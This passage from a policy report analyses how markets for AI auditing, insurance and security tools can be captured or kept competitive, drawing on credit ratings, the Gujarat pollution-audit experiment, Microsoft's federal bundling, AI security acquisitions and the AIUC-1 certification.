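### Whether insurance crowds out regulation

Trout accepts that effective private oversight could discourage governments from building their own expertise. Insurers might also lobby against stricter liability because it would increase their claims, although Trout cites a study of American reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found little sign of insurers having such influence. Private and public oversight can also support each other. Both insurers and the government inspect nuclear plants, so the plants' safety record does not show that insurers could manage alone.

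So far, American lawmakers have chosen direct rules rather than insurance. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some AI companies liable for harm. A year later, the governor signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure and limits financial penalties to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Illinois's compulsory audits go further and will create demand for auditors whether or not insurers take part. The audits could also give insurers some of the evidence they need to price a catastrophe policy, which might make it easier to introduce an insurance mandate later.

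## How created markets are captured, and what keeps them open

A law that makes developers buy audits, or a fund that pays for secure chip enclosures, gives suppliers a reason to influence the rules as well as improve their products. Capture happens when a market's rules or purchases come to serve particular suppliers or testers instead of their original purpose. Capture is often legal, and the people involved may believe they are raising standards.

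### Suppliers who shape the specification

A company with a nearly finished product has the most to gain from lobbying over a specification, because it knows which wording would suit it. Kremer and colleagues warn that such companies may push for terms that include their own approach and exclude their rivals'. Officials may not resist very hard, because once a sponsor has chosen a target and set money aside, those drafting the details tend to care more about getting a product than about saving money.

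The earlier design for a $100 million enclosure fund let an enclosure slow a model by up to 5%. Suppose one supplier's enclosure slows it by 2% and its only rival's by 4%. If the first supplier persuades officials to lower the limit to 3%, it disqualifies its rival without making any model weights safer. If this raised its chance of collecting the whole fund from 50% to 80%, it would gain an average of $30 million in subsidies. The request would sound reasonable because developers want their models to run fast.

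The EU's AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to standards bodies, and a company that follows the resulting standards can presume that it complies with the law. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found 143 people who said they took part in JTC21, the committee responsible for these standards. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, or 55% in total. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. A large company can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, so its staff can sit in several delegations. One participant described experts from seven countries who all made the same point and had the same manager.

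The standards bodies don't publish their membership, so the group relied on sources such as LinkedIn, where corporate staff may be more likely to advertise their work. Its figures also measure presence, not influence. The European Commission replied that technical standards need industry's knowledge and that civil society is better represented in these standards than in those for other safety laws. The Commission (2025) also said its officials were following the drafting much more closely than usual. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports similar complaints about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they come partly from the same campaign group.

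JTC21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that many participants prefer standards that describe good practice to standards with enforceable requirements. Enforceable requirements create customers for testers, whereas a company can often meet a good-practice standard by writing a policy.

Standards bodies could publish every participant's employer and clients, and pay the expenses of small firms and researchers. Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the money. A group that wrote a specification around one company's product would then risk losing to a group that offered better value. Kremer and colleagues don't cite a trial of this idea. The best indirect evidence comes from the US Air Force, whose open contests did more than its tightly specified ones to bring in companies that later won larger contracts.

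### Companies that pay their own testers

Before the crash of 1929, investors paid credit rating agencies for opinions on which bonds were safe. In 1970 the agencies began charging the organisations that issued the bonds, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by a US Senate subcommittee. An issuer that expected a poor rating from one agency could now take its business to another.

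The three largest rating agencies increased their annual revenue from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex products. Senator Carl Levin gave these figures in a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. From 2000 to 2007, Moody's gave its top rating to 42,625 securities backed by home loans, according to the chairman of the government's financial crisis inquiry, quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. Starting in July 2007, Moody's and Standard & Poor's cut the vast majority of their top ratings on mortgage products to junk.

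The rating agencies had been charging issuers for 37 years by then, so the payment model can't be the whole explanation. Many banks and investors misjudged the housing market too. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a study that compared how an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors rated the same companies. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake, which suggests that the payments influenced ratings.

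Reformers mostly left this arrangement in place. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to collect fees upfront, which makes a fee less dependent on the result. The Senate subcommittee wanted the financial regulator to rank agencies by accuracy. According to the trade newspaper Banker & Tradesman, the 2010 financial reform law allowed for such changes but did little about the underlying conflict of interest.

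Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would have the same conflict of interest. AI Frontiers reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Connecticut has already passed a law that lets the state approve up to five IVOs in a pilot. An experiment in India suggests that licensing alone may not keep such bodies honest.

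### How Gujarat made its auditors more honest

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, and a report could cost as little as $200. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

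Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the regulator at 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The other factories reported paying about 24,000 on average. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

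Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

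The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them and could now identify them.

This is strong evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can reduce harm. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the evidence doesn't show which one mattered most. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

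Illinois could try something similar with its compulsory AI audits. If ten developers each paid $1.2 million into a state fund, the fund could assign each developer an auditor for $1 million and pay other auditors to repeat two of the audits. Developers would have to show confidential material to testers they hadn't chosen, and the state would need enough qualified firms to choose from. Rechecking an AI audit would also be harder than rechecking a pollution reading, which has a right answer, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

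A better check might be to plant a known flaw in a copy of the system and see whether the auditor finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Gujarat's experience suggests starting with how auditors are paid and with rechecking their work, since auditor certification and rotation had already failed there.

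### Microsoft's free upgrades

A large vendor can also weaken competition by adding its own safety product to software that customers already use. In 2021, after Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from US agencies, the White House asked technology companies for help. Microsoft promised $150 million of technical services. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated what followed.

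Microsoft gave agencies its advanced security package free for up to a year and sent consultants to install it. The licence that included this package cost nearly 60% more than the one many federal employees had. According to former salespeople, all the Defense Department customers that accepted the offer upgraded to the paid licence when they renewed their agreements. The salespeople also said they had urged agencies to drop rival products as redundant. Two rivals, Trellix and Proofpoint, told ProPublica that they had lost federal business.

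Microsoft says it was responding to an urgent government request, that agencies were free to use other suppliers, and that they kept the upgrades because the products worked well. The Defense Department says it tested several suppliers' products. ProPublica relied heavily on former Microsoft employees, most of them anonymous, and one who gave his name now works for Trellix. The agencies probably got better security sooner than they would have through a normal competition, but the offer made it harder for other suppliers to compete for the same work later.

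Suppose an upgrade costs $60 per user a year after the free trial, and replacing it with a rival's product would cost $90 per user in installation and retraining. In general, an equally good rival can win only if

p < u − k/T

where p is the rival's yearly price, u the price of the upgrade, k the one-off cost of switching and T the length of the new contract in years. With a three-year contract, the rival would have to charge less than $30, half of what the incumbent charges.

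AI developers that offer chatbots to agencies for $1 or less could benefit in the same way, especially if they include their own monitoring tools. An agency would then have little reason to pay for an independent monitor, though the developer's tool might be less likely to flag the developer's mistakes.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar quoted by ProPublica, suggests that the government consider restricting free IT services. An agency could also hold a competition before accepting a trial and compare costs over the whole period of use. Requiring tools to store their records in a common format would also help. If that cut the switching cost from $90 to $15, the rival could charge up to $55. These remedies are plausible, but there is little evidence on how well they work. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Microsoft's bundling by December 2024, according to Android Authority's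 *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal contracts with freebies* (2024). Microsoft denies wrongdoing.

### Who is buying the independent suppliers

Larger companies have bought many of the start-ups that test or protect AI systems. The table lists 15 such deals. Most of the prices come from Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, and most of the 2025 dates from the website Security Careers Help.

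| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | Reported or estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | $500 million |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million |
| May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | $105 million |
| June 2025 | Snyk | Invariant Labs | – |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | $250 million |
| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million |
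| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | $300 million |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million |
| November 2025 | Zscaler | SPLX | – |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | – |
| August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | – |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Opaque Systems | – |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | $400 million |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | $95 million |

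The ten deals with a price total about $3.1 billion, more than Gartner expects customers to spend on securing AI in all of 2026. Consolidation is common across the wider industry. In *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, Kovacs (2026) counted 37 cybersecurity deals in October 2026 alone.

Security companies made 12 of the 15 purchases, and these 12 probably do more good than harm. Otto (2026) explains in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* that Fiddler's software traces what AI agents decide and creates records for audits, while Dreadnode runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents. Owning them doesn't make CrowdStrike a frontier developer, so a bank can still use their tools to check an agent built on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

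Wider distribution can outweigh some loss of quality. An independent tool that prevents 80% of data leaks at 300 companies does as much good as a perfect tool at 240. If a new owner neglects the tool and it prevents only 50% of leaks, but 5,000 companies buy it, it does as much good as a perfect tool at 2,500. Check Point, which bought Lakera, already sells to more than 100,000 organisations, according to Sacra's *Incumbents Bundling AI Security*. However, bundling these tools to spread them can also keep out the next start-up, as Microsoft's free upgrades did.

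OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a different concern, because a customer who uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's model with a rival's now has a reason to doubt the test. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports that Promptfoo's platform simulates attacks on AI models and agents, and that investors had valued the company at $86 million in 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) says OpenAI planned to build the technology into its own platform for AI agents. This could make those agents safer. Promptfoo still works with other developers' models, but Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* predicts that some customers will prefer neutral alternatives. Two of the three it names, Protect AI and SPLX, have also been sold, though to security companies.

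In October, Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, whose technology protects sensitive data while AI systems use it (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). Deals like this could shrink the already small market for protecting frontier models. If one developer buys the best supplier and ends its sales to rival developers, those rivals have to find a replacement or do the work themselves.

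A government that subsidises a product could require any new owner to keep supplying rival developers on the same terms. Accreditation bodies could stop a tester from certifying its parent company's models. A general ban on acquisitions would probably go too far, because investors back start-ups partly in the hope of selling them. A 10% chance of a $400 million sale is worth $40 million on average, and without that prospect some of these companies might never have started.

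Some companies can still stay independent. HiddenLayer, for example, raised $100 million in September 2026 for its AI security platform (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). CNAS wants the US government to issue antitrust guidance that defines acceptable levels of concentration in AI markets. It could cover testers as well as developers.

### Compliance costs that small suppliers can't carry

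Forrester thinks small AI security companies sell themselves early partly because they can't meet every country's requirements for local operations and staff. The cost of meeting such requirements hardly depends on how much a company sells. An approval that costs $500,000 a year takes 25% of revenue at a company with $2 million in sales, but 0.1% at one with $500 million.

The larger company may therefore support the requirement even though it also has to pay. If the requirement drives out enough small rivals to raise the larger company's sales by 1%, or $5 million, and the company keeps 20% of that, it gains $1 million, twice the $500,000 it pays to meet the requirement.

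Some of these costs are worth imposing, because buyers are poorly served when anyone can issue a certificate. According to Armilla AI's *UK AI audit standard aims to crack down on 'wild west' operators*, "hundreds" of unchecked groups were offering AI audits when Britain's national standards body prepared a standard for auditors. Armilla isn't neutral, since it sells AI insurance and supports the standard.

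Governments can keep the requirement and reduce its cost to small firms. They could accept one another's approvals, charge fees in proportion to sales, or pay for a company's first assessment. The Air Force's open contests suggest that small upfront payments can help.

Faster approvals help small suppliers, but they could result from either less paperwork or less checking. FedRAMP sped up its approvals in 2025, and ProPublica reports that it now operates with "an absolute minimum of support staff". ProPublica also reports that FedRAMP had earlier approved a Microsoft product despite serious doubts about its security, partly because it lacked the resources to continue the review. Rechecking a random sample of approved products would help to show whether checks have become less thorough.

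### Writing the standard and selling the insurance

AIUC combines several of these roles. It runs the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the standard's auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it certifies. The audit firm Schellman collects evidence and writes reports.

AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, argues that insurance keeps the company honest. He told VentureBeat that insurers "have an incentive to tell the truth" because they will lose customers to cheaper rivals if they exaggerate a risk and will have to pay the claims if they understate it.

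Sellers pay to be certified under AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and AIUC earns more if more of them pass. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings and cites another critic, Zack Korman, who sees conflicts of interest at every step. Some companies are also involved both in setting the standard and in being certified under it. UiPath, which holds a certificate, gave technical advice on the standard, according to the testing firm Mindgard.

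Kvist's argument depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. Kvist also told VentureBeat that the balance sheets of large insurers would back the policies. If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC's own losses could be small. Suppose it earns $65,000 in fees and commission from a customer whose agent should have failed, and the agent's faults add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a $5 million claim. Leniency pays when

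f > s × Δp × L

where f is the income from the customer, s the share of claims that AIUC bears, Δp the added chance of a claim and L its size. The faults add an average of $100,000 a year in claims, so leniency would be profitable unless AIUC bore at least 65% of them. The large insurers might eventually notice and stop working with AIUC, which would strengthen its incentive to be strict. But if a customer buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC bears no claims at all.

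The argument also gives more reason to expect honest pricing than honest certification, because an insurer that knows an agent is risky can charge more for the policy and still certify the agent. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one credit rating agency whose internal monitoring team judged complex products more accurately than the team that issued the ratings, so a company can assess a product accurately and still publish a more flattering rating.

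The historical evidence partly supports both sides. Underwriters Laboratories earned wide trust with insurers' backing, but CSIS concludes that cyber insurance never developed the checks that would have let insurers reduce risk instead of just pricing it.

AIUC employs some of the researchers who favour AI insurance and audits. It is also one of eight named funders of AVERI, the non-profit Brundage founded to promote audits of frontier developers, according to Fortune (2026). These ties make independent evidence more valuable, though they don't make the research wrong.

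AIUC could help settle the dispute by publishing how it divides losses with the large insurers. It could also let an outside body retest a random fifth of certified agents, as the engineers did in Gujarat. If insurance keeps AIUC honest, the retests should find fewer undeserved passes among agents it insures than among those it only certifies. If the critics are right, undeserved passes should be common in both groups, and perhaps more common among its most profitable customers.

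Claims data would also help, but only if there were a lot of it. Suppose certified agents have a 4% yearly chance of a claim and similar uncertified agents have 8%. With 200 agents in each group, the expected difference is eight claims, which could easily arise by chance. With 1,000 in each group, it is 40, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Careful companies may also be more likely to seek certification, so a fair comparison would require something like offering free certification to a randomly chosen half of applicants.

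### Signs of a competitive market

Before it spends any money, a sponsor should decide what data to collect, because suppliers will have less reason to agree to it once they have contracts. The table gives five measures and the main way each could mislead.

| Sign | What to measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Sales won by suppliers that didn't help to write the rules | New testers may compete by being lenient |
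| Switching | How many customers change supplier, and what it costs them | Customers may be looking for an easier test |
| Price | The price of the same work over time | The supplier may be doing less work |
| Failed certifications | First-attempt failures, compared with independent retests | Weak applicants may not apply |
| Harm prevented | Losses among similar buyers with and without the product | Rare disasters don't show up |

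New suppliers are already entering the market for AIUC-1 audits, including Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation. This gives sellers more choice of auditor, but Zeltser warns that auditors competing for repeat business have damaged SOC 2, an older security certificate, by promising to be "fast and easy". New suppliers are better evidence that a market is open when buyers can judge the product, as with the Serum Institute's cheaper pneumococcal vaccine.

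Sponsors should be more careful when interpreting a falling price for audits. In Gujarat, the low price was a warning sign, because nobody could have done the work properly for that money. If the price of basic audits of frontier developers fell from $300,000 to $50,000, the sponsor should check whether software had replaced some of the testers' work or the testers were doing less.

A cluster of scores that barely pass can also be a sign of false results. In Gujarat, false readings clustered just below the legal limit. If an agent must block 99.5% of attacks to pass, a sponsor could count how many agents score between 99.5% and 99.6%. Honest sellers may also create a cluster there if they improve their agents until they pass and then stop. Retests can distinguish real improvement from false scores, because agents that have really improved should score about the same again.

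Retests also show whether a low failure rate means that most agents are safe or that the certifier is passing many that should fail. Suppose a certifier fails two of 100 agents, and independent testers find that a fifth of the other 98 should have failed too. Then about 22 of the 100 were below the standard, and the certifier caught fewer than one in ten of them.

Harm is the hardest to measure, but sponsors can sometimes do so while they introduce a product. A health service with enough money to install monitoring software in 200 of its 400 hospitals this year could choose the 200 by lottery and compare data leaks in the two groups before the rest get the software. Thefts of frontier model weights are too rare for this comparison, so the sponsor could instead pay testers to try to extract a planted file from the enclosures developers have actually installed, and publish how often they succeed.
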